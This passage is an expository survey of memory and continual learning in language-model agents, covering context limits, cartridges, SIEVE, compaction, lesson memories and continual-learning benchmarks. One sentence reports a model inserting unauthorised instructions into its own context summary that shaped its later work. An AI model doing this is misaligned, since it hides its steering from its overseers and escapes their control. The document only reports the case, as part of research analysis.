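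The limit for context can fall when the material is too long for the window. If the part of the manual that fits holds only 2 of the 10 bits, the context can save at most 2 + 1 = 3 bits, however capable the model is. A model fine-tuned on the whole manual can still save up to 11.

Chlon and Huang confirmed this with a transformer of about 104,000 weights, trained to solve regression problems from examples in its context. They limited the context window to the last 8 or 16 examples and supplied up to 1,024. The gain from fine-tuning rose from 0.9 bits with 32 examples to 10.7 with 1,024, close to the maximum of 11.5. Fine-tuning became better than the 8-example window at 128 examples and the 16-example window at 256. When all the examples fitted in the window, using context was better by 2.7 to 7.0 bits, and every fine-tuning schedule they tried made the predictions worse.

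Weights can also hold only a limited amount of information. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each can store at most 128 billion bits, and fine-tuning all of them does not raise that limit. New material has to share this space with everything the model learned in pretraining, although we can't tell from the limit alone how much room is left.

These formulas describe averages. Their information terms are known exactly only for specially designed tasks, so the company could not calculate how many bits its manual contains. It could still compare both methods on new questions, and Chlon and Huang provide a statistical test for this comparison.

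### The memory cost of a long context

Even if a context holds everything the agent needs, its key-value cache takes up memory. Take a model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer, 128 numbers in each key or value, and 2 bytes per number:

32 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token

The first 2 counts the key and the value, and the second is the number of bytes. A context of 100,000 tokens needs about 13 GB, and the 1-million-token log of 500 commands in the records program would need 131 GB. The model's 8 billion weights take up 16 GB at 2 bytes each. An H100, a common AI processor with 80 GB of memory, has 64 GB left after loading them, enough for four contexts of 100,000 tokens.

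Long contexts also slow the model down, because attention has to read the whole cache for each new token. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) measured how many tokens per second an 8-billion-parameter Llama model could produce on one H100 when serving as many users as possible. The rate fell by a factor of 77 when the context grew from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens.

### Training a small cache

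Eyuboglu and colleagues proposed a method that lies between reading a document and fine-tuning on it. They freeze the model's weights and train a much smaller key-value cache, called a cartridge, to replace the document. A cartridge with 2,000 positions takes as much memory as 2,000 tokens of text, but its keys and values need not match any real text. Training works as follows:

1. Software divides the document into pieces of 512 to 4,096 tokens.
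2. With one piece in its context, the model writes a question or request and then a response. General instructions make it vary these, for instance by asking for summaries or practical uses.
3. The cartridge starts out as the ordinary cache for the first tokens of the document.
4. Training adjusts the cartridge until the model, with only the cartridge, predicts each token of these exchanges much as it did with the original piece in context.

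The researchers first tried training cartridges to predict the document itself. The model could then recite the text almost perfectly but did poorly on other kinds of questions. As in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, training worked better on text the model had written while using the material.

Across several tests, cartridges matched the quality of the full context with 38.6 times less memory on average. At that ratio, the 13 GB cache would shrink to 0.34 GB, and the H100 could hold nearly 190 caches instead of four.

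On Kalamang, the method also let the model use a grammar book longer than its context window. The full book takes up 484,000 tokens in the format the researchers used, but the Llama model's window held only about 130,000. A cartridge trained on the whole book scored 11.0 chrF points higher than the model did with the first 130,000 tokens in its context. It did about as well as the model did with a 60,000-token version, which the test's creators had made by cutting irrelevant material by hand.

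A cartridge is more worthwhile the more often people use the document. Training one took about 30 minutes on eight H100s, or 14,400 GPU-seconds. If one H100 takes 10 seconds to process a 100,000-token document, training takes as much GPU time as processing the document 1,440 times. Storing the ordinary cache between questions avoids most of this repeated processing, so a cartridge then mainly saves memory and speeds up answers. A cartridge also needs retraining when the document changes, so it would suit a finished manual better than the agent's log, which grows with every command.

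Laguna and colleagues found another drawback of cartridges in September 2026. They disturbed a model's answers to unrelated questions even more than the full document did. Asked about Saturn, for example, a model might wrongly attribute its answer to the document. The training data include only questions about the document, so cartridges aren't trained to leave other answers unchanged. The researchers largely solved the problem in two ways: adding general questions to the training data, with the model's ordinary predictions as the target, and using a small classifier to remove the cartridge when a question is unrelated to the document.

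Combining cartridges can also fail. In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) trained one cartridge for each of 20 fictional patient records. With only the right patient's cartridge loaded, Qwen3-8B answered 73.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. With all 20 loaded, it scored 26.0%, below the 37.5% it scored with no records. When the researchers trained the cartridges together, so that the model practised with irrelevant ones present, it scored 77.8% with all 20 loaded. Eyuboglu and colleagues had combined separately trained cartridges successfully, but only in pairs.

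The safe amount of compression depends on the document. When Hardalov and colleagues raised the compression from 2x to 100x, accuracy fell only from 81.1% to 77.3% on the patient records, but from 62.7% to 23.0% on financial reports with many tables. With the full documents, accuracy was 87.4% on the patient records and 66.8% on the financial reports. A manual full of codes and field names might behave more like the financial reports.

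### Training weights from written rules

*SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026) goes further and trains the weights. It needs only the written material and three example questions, without answers. A model splits the material into separate rules or facts and invents questions to which some of them apply. For each question, it checks which rules or facts are relevant and writes an answer with only those in its context. Training then teaches the same model to give that answer with none of them in its context.

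One test used 30 discount rules for a shop. The model had to calculate the price of a basket to the cent, given the customer, the goods and any promotional code. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-8B after training, when it no longer had access to the rules:

| Training questions | Rules in context when the model wrote the training answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The three examples | All 30 | 3% |
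| About 8,000 invented questions | All 30 | 30% |
| About 8,000 invented questions | Only the relevant ones | 36% |

The best trained version did 37.7% better, in relative terms, than the original model with all the rules in its context. The rules easily fit in the context window, so Chlon and Huang's result suggests that the original model used them poorly. The training answers it wrote were better when it saw only the relevant rules, which also suggests this weakness.

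For Kalamang, Asawa and colleagues used about 50,000 tokens of grammar and parallel sentences and generated 16,000 training examples. Translating into English without the book, Qwen3-8B had these chrF scores:

| Method | chrF |
|---|---|
| No material | 15.88 |
| Cartridge | 19.10 |
| SIEVE | 24.48 |

It is less clear how this compares with giving the model the book in context. Asawa and colleagues write in one passage that SIEVE matched that approach, and in another that both SIEVE and the cartridge fell short of it. The cartridge score also depends on the setup, since Eyuboglu and colleagues scored above 30 on the same task with Llama models and different training data.

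The method depends on a model that can already use the material. On the discount rules, Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.5% with the rules in its context and 3.4% after training. A model that misapplies the rules also produces faulty training answers.

### Eight methods and four kinds of change

The comparisons so far involve a single body of material. A company's procedures change, and an update that helps today may damage something the model learned earlier. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of updating a system as new material arrives in stages:

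| Family | Method | What changes at each stage |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | GEPA | A model repeatedly rewrites the prompt and keeps the versions that score best |
| Prompts | ACE | A model edits a file of advice |
| Supervised training | SFT | Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers |
| Supervised training | SDFT | Fine-tuning that also keeps the model close to its own earlier predictions |
| Reinforcement learning | GRPO | Training favours attempts that score above their group's average |
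| Reinforcement learning | SDPO | Training favours the better of two answers the model has written |
| Compressed context | Cartridges | A new small cache for each stage |
| Compressed context | In-place TTT | Some weights change temporarily while the model reads an input |

Most of the tests used Qwen3-8B without extended reasoning. They covered four kinds of change: new subjects, changed facts, slow trends, and changes that an agent causes by its own actions.

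In the test on new subjects, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer finance questions, then biology questions, with 500 training examples for each. GEPA raised finance accuracy by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above its starting level on all three subjects. Some of the forgetting may be only of the answer format, because each subject required a different format and answers in any other format scored zero. The test also kept only the latest prompt, whereas a company could save its finance prompt and reload it when needed.

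A context that keeps examples from every task avoids this overwriting. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans* that some models remembered artificial tasks better when practice on each was spread out, and best when the spacing was intermediate.

The researchers found changed facts by comparing monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. A good update should teach the model the new facts without damaging its knowledge of the ones that stayed the same. GEPA scored highest on changed facts, with 0.24 out of 1 in the last stage, but its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's fell from about 0.30 to 0.15.

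Much of this damage came from poor data, because many of the "changes" were only edits to formatting or wording. When the researchers removed these and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, SDFT and SDPO no longer damaged stable facts. SFT and SDFT did not learn the new facts, while SDPO and GRPO scored about 0.22 in the last stage. The untrained model scored 0.17 in the SDPO comparison, but with only 50 test questions per stage, a difference of 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

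The test may also have favoured GEPA, which chose its prompts by their scores on a validation set that contained changed facts. The supervised and reinforcement learning methods trained on a separate list of 500 facts, while cartridges and In-place TTT used Wikipedia articles. If the list did not overlap with the test questions, a model trained on it could have learned every fact and still failed.

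For the slow trend, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. SDFT's accuracy on later years climbed to about 62%, while cartridges stayed between 55% and 58%. GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse on later years. SDFT's advantage is uncertain because few later years remained towards the end and each had only 50 test reports.

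In the last test, agents carried out chains of actions in web applications, where each step depended on the one before. An agent might create an email label, rename it, and then apply it to a message under its new name. The table shows how often agents completed every step of a chain in a copy of Gmail:

| Agent | One step | Three steps | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no updates | – | 32.4% | – | – |
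| Qwen3-32B with an ACE file | – | 46.5% | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning | 60.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 6.7% |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B completed no chains of three or more steps. The two models learned from different material, so these results do not show whether context or weight updates work better. The advice file came from about 25 to 30 of the larger model's chains. For three-step chains alone, the smaller model trained on successful runs from a set of 1,360 that the larger model produced.

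Without weight updates, other models also failed on long chains. DeepSeek-V3.2, with a window of 128,000 tokens, completed 70% of the one-step Gmail tasks, 23% of the five-step chains and none of the ten-step ones. The researchers link this decline to the software summarising the history when it nearly fills the window, which removes details the agent still needs. A bigger window did not solve the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which can read 1 million tokens, completed only 7% of the three-step chains.

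## Keeping what was learned when the context fills up

A job that lasts several days produces a longer history than any current window can hold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, including up to 922,000 for input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) both list about 1 million. Llama 4 Scout has a larger window, but *The State of Context Engineering* (Breunig, 2026) reports that it never caught on.

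The agent on the records program would fill its context on the first day. Some of the contents must then be removed, and the agent will lose whatever it learned from them unless that knowledge is kept in another form.

### Decline before the window is full

Models often use long contexts less effectively than short ones. In a Google test called MRCR v2, a long conversation contains eight very similar requests, and the model must reproduce the response to one of them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page reports an average score of 91.8% for 128,000 tokens, but 54.0% at 1 million.

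This test only requires the model to find a passage. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) compared such recall with two harder uses of a context. State tracking means working out the current situation from a long series of changes, such as where a ball is after many cup swaps. Pattern learning means predicting something new from many observations, such as a chess player's next move from a record of earlier games. An agent on the records program needs recall to look up error 417, state tracking to know which accounts exist after hundreds of batches, and pattern learning to infer how the program behaves.

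The researchers tested 30 models on contexts of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. At the longest length, models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were close to perfect on recall. But on three of the six state-tracking tasks, the leading models often did no better than simple strategies such as guessing. Between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, some models' scores on the new tasks fell by as much as 80%. Pattern learning sometimes improved at first and then declined, although extra observations should make the task easier. The state-tracking scores may understate what an agent can do, because the researchers told the models not to use code, and an agent could write a short program to keep count of the accounts.

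Shortening a context early, before its length causes trouble, can make a model's performance fall faster as tasks get longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested this on tasks of 2 to 32 steps, such as keeping several account balances up to date. The model took the same steps with either the full history or only recent turns and a carried-over record of the state. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and by about 50% with the shortened one.

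Mittal concludes that the number of dependent steps, not context length, causes the decline. This conclusion holds only for short histories and for the nine models in the study, which were mostly small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The study does show that removing history itself hurts performance, even when the window has plenty of room.

### What compaction removes

The simplest memory is the raw transcript, all of which stays in the context window until the window is full. Anthropic distinguishes three ways to make room after that. The software can clear old tool results and keep only a record that each command ran. It can replace the history with a summary, a method called compaction. Or the agent can write notes to outside storage and read them later. Anthropic's *Context windows* page recommends compaction as the main strategy for long-running work.

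*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical way to shorten the context. When the context reaches 80% of its limit, the software has a model summarise the history. The initial instructions and the ten most recent events stay word for word, and the summary replaces everything in between.

At 2,000 tokens per command, this happens on the records program after about 370 commands. Suppose that in batch 12 the agent entered a new account and then its invoice, and the program rejected the invoice. In batch 13 it entered the invoice first, and both changes went through. It has entered every invoice first since then. The last ten events before compaction are all address changes, whose order makes no difference. Anything the agent has learned about order must therefore survive in the summary. A model might write any of these:

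| Text of the summary | What the agent can do afterwards |
|---|---|
| "Batch 12 failed and went through after re-entry. 3,140 records moved so far." | It has no information about order and will probably enter the next account before its invoice |
| "Be careful about the order of entry before sealing." | It can tell that order matters, but not which order is right |
| "Sealing runs changes from last to first, so enter an invoice before its account. Batch 12 failed the other way round." | It can order a new batch, including one with refunds |

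The first summary is an accurate progress report, but it loses the skill because it records what happened to the batch without explaining why. If the program rejects the next batch, the agent can relearn the rule after that one failure. But the agent may not notice its mistake if the program accepts the batch and attaches the invoice to the wrong account.

The company can test a summary with the same checks it would use on the full log. Before the software deletes anything, a fresh session gets only the summary and a new batch to put in order. If the session fails, the software still has the log, and the model can use it to write a better summary.

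A summary can also preserve mistakes. Breunig's example of a persistent error is Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon. In the 1996 game a thirsty guard wants lemonade, but in the 2004 remake he wants tea. The model wrongly concluded that it needed the tea and spent many hours looking for it. An error like this could pass from one summary to the next after the evidence against it is gone. *Context Language Models* (Shao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites a further danger that OpenAI reported in September 2026. A model put unauthorised instructions into its own summary, and these affected its later work.

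### Reflections, lessons and playbooks

Other methods save what the agent should do differently. In Reflexion, the agent writes a comment on a failed attempt, which the software adds to the next attempt's prompt. After batch 12, the comment might read, "The program rejected the invoice because its account did not exist yet. Next time, try entering the invoice first." Kwon and colleagues found that replacing raw attempts with reflections made a model much less likely to repeat its earlier programs. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) objects that methods such as Reflexion build a context for a single interaction and accumulate no lasting knowledge.

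ExpeL and ReasoningBank keep lessons for use in later tasks. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how both work. ExpeL first attempts a set of practice tasks, with up to three retries each. A model then extracts general advice from the successes and failures, and the software saves the successful trajectories. On a new task, the prompt contains the advice and the saved trajectories most similar to that task, two for household tasks and up to six for questions about Wikipedia.

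ReasoningBank learns while it works, storing lessons rather than raw trajectories. After each task, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded and writes lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and up to five sentences of content. For a new task, the software compares the task's text with the stored entries and adds the three closest matches to the prompt. *ReasoningBank* (2025) reports that these lessons consistently improve performance and reduce redundant exploration. In Zhao and colleagues' tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, the agent also did worse without its lessons in all four groups of tasks: shopping, site management, a discussion forum and maps.

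*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), or ACE, keeps a single playbook and revises it. The agent attempts a task, a model reflects on the attempt, and a model edits the playbook based on that reflection. The playbook is then included in the agent's context for later tasks. In the Gmail tests, an ACE playbook raised Qwen3-32B's success rate on three-step chains by 14 percentage points compared with using no playbook.

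A fixed editing procedure may not suit every task. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) has an agent improve the procedure as well as the text it edits. The resulting contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task. The method reached higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer practice attempts.

### Models that edit their own context

In most of these methods, software controls when to save or remove text, but Devoto and colleagues gave the model that control. They showed the model how full its context was and let it replace any range of events with a summary. The software archived the originals under their event numbers so the model could restore them.

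The benefit grew as the context limit shrank. On 90 questions about US government finances, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 21% with automatic compaction and 56% when it managed its own context. After 19% of its compactions, it went back to the archive for something it had removed. The gains also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 edited its context in only 4% of tasks, and at small limits it did worse managing its own context than with automatic compaction.

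Some models also compacted too early without an instruction to consider compaction only when the context was 85% full. With a limit of 128,000 tokens and no such instruction, Kimi K3 first compacted when its context was a median of 29% full. At that limit and above, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than with automatic compaction.

Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Lose the Thread*, tried a more drastic approach. Their agent uses tools to save its plan and verified facts, then erase everything else except its instructions and the task. On GAIA, a test that requires web research, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 65.0% with these tools and 60.2% without them. The tools alone raised the score of the much smaller Qwen3-8B only from 19.4% to 20.4%. Training raised it to 42.8%, but much of the training consisted of successful and failed web searches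 by Claude Sonnet 4, so some of the gain may have come from better searching.

Shao and colleagues removed the fixed tools altogether. An ordinary language model can only add to its context, while a Context Language Model can rewrite it:

ordinary model: next context = old context + new output

Context Language Model: next context = f(old context)

The function f can be any change the model makes. In practice, the context is a file that the model can edit with ordinary computer commands, and the software loads the edited version before the next turn. In one run, a model that supervised several others kept a scoreboard of their progress. It edited the scoreboard 163 times and kept its context at 6,000 to 8,000 tokens.

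The method works without special training. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult research questions, Qwen3.6-27B scored 59.4% with a limit of 32,000 tokens, compared with about 53% when software summarised the history automatically.

Shao and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, with reinforcement learning. The training rewarded correct answers, and the researchers tested a bonus for economical ones:

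bonus = (average cost of successful attempts − cost of this attempt) / average cost of successful attempts

If two attempts succeed at costs of 1 and 3, the average is 2 and the bonuses are 0.5 and −0.5. A failed attempt gets no bonus, so the model cannot gain by deleting text it needs. The bonus reduced the cost without a clear loss of accuracy. The researchers gave a model with automatic summaries the same training for comparison. The last column shows computation in thousands of trillions of operations per question:

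| Qwen3.5-9B on BrowseComp-Plus | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Computation after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic summaries | 34.7% | 42.1% | 2.19 |
| Edits its own context | 28.8% | 42.5% | 1.34 |

Before training, the small model was less accurate when it edited its context than when it worked with summaries. After training, the two approaches were equally accurate, so the remaining advantage of editing was that it used 39% less computation. The benchmark mainly tests whether an agent keeps facts it has found, so it gives only indirect evidence about whether a procedure, such as ordering a batch, would survive the edits.

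A change near the start of the context normally forces the software to recompute the key-value cache for all the text after it. Shao and colleagues avoid much of this work by reusing the old cache for text that has not changed. Those keys and values were computed before the edit, so they can still carry information from the passage that the model deleted. Some information about batch 12 might therefore remain in the cache after its text is gone, in a form nobody could read or check.

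### Agents that ignore their lessons

Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents use what they save by damaging the memories before the agents read them. The experiments covered ExpeL, ReasoningBank and two similar systems in nine test environments. The researchers emptied the raw trajectories, shuffled their steps or replaced them with trajectories from unrelated tasks. They also emptied or corrupted the condensed lessons, or replaced them with irrelevant remarks or strings of symbols.

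Damaging the raw trajectories lowered performance on most tasks, especially when the researchers emptied or replaced them. Damaging the lessons often changed little, perhaps because the trajectories already held the same information. But results were similar in ReasoningBank, where the agent had only lessons. Removing them from the prompt hurt the agent's performance, while replacing them with irrelevant text or meaningless symbols made almost no difference.

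The pattern also appeared in larger and newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated that the lessons in the prompt contributed little to the output in every layer, while the current attempt dominated the later layers.

Lessons sometimes hurt performance. Zhao and colleagues looked at WebArena tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. In 79% of Qwen3-32B's shopping failures of this kind, the lessons had distracted the agent from its goal. In other cases, the agent acted on an assumption that did not fit the current page, or stopped too early because a lesson suggested what it would find.

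These findings matter for any skill that has to outlast its original context, because compaction replaces the raw history that agents use with condensed advice that they often ignore. The third summary in the example contains the right rule, but the agent could still follow its prior and enter the account first. GPT-5.1 showed the same weakness on CL-bench, where it broke many rules it had already listed.

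The study doesn't show, however, that agents would ignore every lesson. In one published example of a corrupted lesson, the researchers replaced a few words with error codes but left most of the advice to check exact names, so the lesson is still easy to understand. The irrelevant and meaningless versions are stronger tests, and they suggest that the content of the original lessons mattered little. But the original lessons were often vague, such as advice to refine a search that returns the wrong results. A capable model would probably do this anyway, so such advice only reminds it of a skill it already has.

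Some tasks also required little help from memory. On 100 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, which asks for facts from several articles, ExpeL scored 62 with intact memories and 63 to 65 with damaged ones, whether the trajectories or the lessons were damaged. This test therefore provides little evidence about either kind of memory. None of the experiments replaced a specific lesson with a plausible false one, which would be like telling the agent that the program runs changes in the usual order.

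Lessons have helped most clearly when they contained information specific to the task. The ACE file came from the same copy of Gmail that the agent later used, and GPT-4.1 did at least as well with a written summary of many examples as with the examples themselves. Models may also be getting better at using notes. When Anthropic had models play the card game Slay the Spire in 2026, saving notes in files improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times more than Claude Opus 4.8's. It is unclear from that comparison whether Fable 5 wrote better notes or used them better.

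For the records program, the evidence favours keeping both a specific rule and the raw record of batches 12 and 13. The two batches take only a few thousand tokens, and the agent can follow them as an example if it makes little use of the rule. The rest of the log can go into an archive.

### Memory in a small network

Archives, lessons and playbooks must all return to the context as text. McDermott, Heath and Parhi (2026), in *Lifelong In-Context Learning with Transformers Requires Parametric Forms of Attention*, argue that this cannot work for a lifetime of experience on fixed hardware. Ordinary attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so the total work roughly quadruples when the text doubles in length, and the key-value cache keeps growing. They propose replacing the cache with a small network of constant size that trains while the model reads, learning to produce each token's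 value from its key. The main model's weights do not change.

In a simple version, the memory is a matrix M, and each key k has length 1. To store a value v, the software makes this update:

new M = M + (v − Mk)kᵀ

The term in brackets is the memory's error, so the update corrects the output for this key exactly, but it can also corrupt values stored under similar keys. Suppose an empty memory stores the value 4 under one key, then 10 under a second key whose dot product with the first is 0.5. Before the second update, the memory's output for the second key is 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the error is 8. The update raises that output to 10, but it also adds 8 × 0.5 = 4 to the output for the first key, which is now 8 instead of 4.

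A larger network or repeated training can reduce this interference, but both require more computation. McDermott and colleagues acknowledge that current designs either have too little capacity or need computationally intensive updates, and they treat lifelong learning as an open problem. Dorovatas and colleagues object more strongly, arguing that a trainable memory moves forgetting from the main model to another component. They don't consider stored text a lasting solution either, because it grows without limit or must be compressed so much that important details are lost.

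They instead propose combining lasting memory with occasional weight updates, in two phases. While working, the agent would retrieve memories into its context and save new ones, so it could use a lesson immediately. Between jobs, the system would replay what it had stored and train the main model on it, then condense the store and discard what it no longer needed. They compare this to how the brain records events quickly and absorbs them into long-term knowledge more slowly, often during sleep. Infrequent updates should disturb existing abilities less than constant ones.

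The proposal is a research plan with no experiment. Its parts have had mixed results so far. SIEVE trained some written rules into a model's weights, but most methods that updated a model in stages lost some of what it had learned earlier. The slow update also depends on the quality of the fast memory. If compaction on Monday drops the reverse-order rule and the batches that revealed it, weekend training on the saved notes cannot put the rule into the weights.

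## Whether agents improve over a long sequence of tasks

Continual learning means using experience from earlier tasks to do later ones better. An agent can save the right notes and still not improve. Most tests of AI systems can't detect continual learning because they start every task with an empty context. Rising scores over a sequence of tasks don't prove it either, since the later tasks may be easier. A strong model can also score well throughout without learning anything.

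### Separating learning from starting ability

One solution is to run the agent through the same tasks twice. In the first run, the agent does the tasks in order and keeps its context, notes and any other memory. In the second, software clears all of this before each task. The gain on task t is the difference:

gain on task t = reward with memory kept − reward with memory cleared

Suppose two models enter the same four batches into test copies of the records program, and the reward is the share of records that arrive intact:

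| Batch | Stronger model, cleared | Stronger model, kept | Weaker model, cleared | Weaker model, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The stronger model earns a higher reward, but its average gain is 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the weaker model. Both models do better on batch 3 than on batch 2 even with their memory cleared, so batch 3 is easier. The subtraction removes this difference in difficulty.

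A model that starts at 0.70 can gain at most 0.30, so researchers also divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (average kept − average cleared) / (maximum − average cleared)

The stronger model gains 0.05 out of a possible 0.30, or 17%, and the weaker one gains 0.20 out of a possible 0.60, or 33%. The company should still choose the stronger model for four batches, but the weaker one might overtake it over four hundred.

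### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to six sequences with 301 tasks in total. The benchmark is unrelated to CL-bench, despite the similar name. Parth Asawa leads the project and also led the work on SIEVE.

| Sequence | Tasks | What an agent can learn from earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing faults in one body of software | 19 | How the code is organised |
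| Monitoring radio signals | 90 | Which channels are in use, including ones that are silent at the moment |
| Estimating survival in medical studies | 20 | How studies with different definitions relate to one another |
| Answering questions from a database | 40 | The layout of the tables and their odd data formats |
| Playing poker | 120 | The fixed habits of the opponent |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | How sales grow at each store |

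The tasks in each sequence share a hidden structure that the agent can't have learned in pretraining but can work out from the feedback it receives. The researchers couldn't just string together questions from existing tests, because solving one competition math problem hardly helps with the next. Two or three specialists in the field checked that each sequence was realistic and that experience should help.

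For instance, the database holds Amazon product reviews under unhelpful names, such as a column called "vrf" that records whether a purchase was verified. Prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction it leaves unused. An agent that needs 12 queries for its first question and three for its tenth raises its reward from 0.2 to 0.8. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change some formats, so some of what the agent has learned is now wrong.

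The researchers compared several ways of carrying experience forward from one task to the next. The simplest keeps the whole history in the context. In the notepad version, the model updates a page of notes at every turn. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, while ACE maintains the kind of playbook described earlier. They also tested Claude Code and Codex, commercial coding agents that compact their context as it grows.

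The mid-2026 ranking on the *Continual Learning Bench* page of Snorkel AI, which helped build the test, is sorted by reward. A reward of 0 is the score of GPT-5.4 with its memory cleared, and 1 is the maximum. The gain is normalised as above, and the cost covers one run of all six sequences.

| Memory | Model | Reward | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.196 | 0.241 | $30 |
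| Whole history | GPT-5.4 | 0.189 | 0.189 | $18 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.241 | $39 |
| Whole history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.183 | 0.195 | $50 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 0.148 | 0.224 | $18 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.132 | 0.182 | $32 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 0.104 | 0.156 | $14 |
| Whole history | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.092 | 0.155 | $8 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 0.066 | 0.077 | $63 |
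| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 0.057 | 0.120 | $27 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.003 | 0.081 | $13 |
| Whole history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.076 | 0.036 | $15 |

The leading system has no special memory. ACE cost twice as much as that system and gained about a third as much. Claude Opus 4.7 is larger than Sonnet 4.6 but gained less, much like the stronger model in the example.

The rewards mostly support Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that plain context beats dedicated memory systems, but the gains are less clear. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 had a higher gain than the whole history, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did. Mem0's lower reward and higher gain imply that it performed worse with its memory empty. A system can therefore have a higher gain because its baseline is lower, which is one reason to report the reward and the cost as well.

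Small differences in the ranking mean little. The paper reports a reward of 0.223 and a gain of 0.254 for the leader, each with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.04. For GPT-5.4 with its whole history, the interval is about ±0.09. The paper also reports a gain of 0.078 for GPT-5.4's notepad, half the figure on the website.

The results also differed widely between sequences. With the whole history, the Sonnet 4.6 agent learned most clearly in sales forecasting and radio monitoring. In one published radio example, the current scan doesn't show a channel, but the agent reports it because it appeared in two earlier scans. In the database sequence, the agent gained largely by avoiding the zero scores that were frequent when its memory was cleared. It learned almost nothing useful about the software, the poker opponent or the medical studies. Claude Code achieved 65% of the possible gain in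 sales forecasting and 44% in the database sequence.

The researchers haven't published human scores, and for many of the tasks no one knows how well an ideal learner would do, so a gain of 0.241 doesn't mean the agent learned a quarter of what a person would have.

A positive gain also doesn't show what the agent learned. Clearing the memory is like the first of the four checks for acquisition, in which the model has to do the task without the material. The last check would need a third run, with a memory from a different database or opponent. This matters because a history can help even when its most informative part is wrong, as Kwon and colleagues' results with false rewards show.

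### Old lessons in new conditions

An agent on a long sequence of tasks needs to keep knowledge that still applies and replace knowledge that no longer does. Researchers call the first ability stability and the second plasticity. Asawa and colleagues estimated stability from the gain on the first task after conditions change, because the agent has had no feedback on the new conditions yet. They estimated plasticity from the gain on the tasks that follow.

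Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system but adapted less well. The whole-history systems and Claude Code adapted fastest. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its whole history showed almost no stable learning. They improved within each set of conditions but lost most of the benefit when conditions changed.

Asawa (2026), in *Beyond Static Intelligence*, describes a failure of each kind. In sales forecasting, an agent decided that its forecast was too high and lowered it. When the next feedback suggested that the new forecast was too low, the agent went back to its first forecast instead of choosing a number in between. In the medical sequence, an agent with a notepad dismissed relevant definitions because it thought they belonged to a different study. More storage would not have helped, because the agent already had the definitions.

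Agents also kept outdated beliefs about the database, even though the researchers had told them about the change. In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Asawa suggested that once an agent has written a belief into its notes, it may trust the note and find the belief harder to revise. This is a guess, but it fits the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the tea. If an update to the records program made sealed batches run in order of entry, an old note that they run in reverse order would cause mistakes that an agent without notes might avoid.

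Whether a test can detect such effects depends on how its tasks are related. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of sequence across coding, web research and language tasks. In the controlled kind, earlier tasks produce partial solutions, evidence or procedures that later tasks can reuse. For the records program, this could mean a batch of invoices, then a batch of refunds, then a batch that draws on the work from both. In the naive kind, nobody has checked whether later tasks can reuse earlier work.

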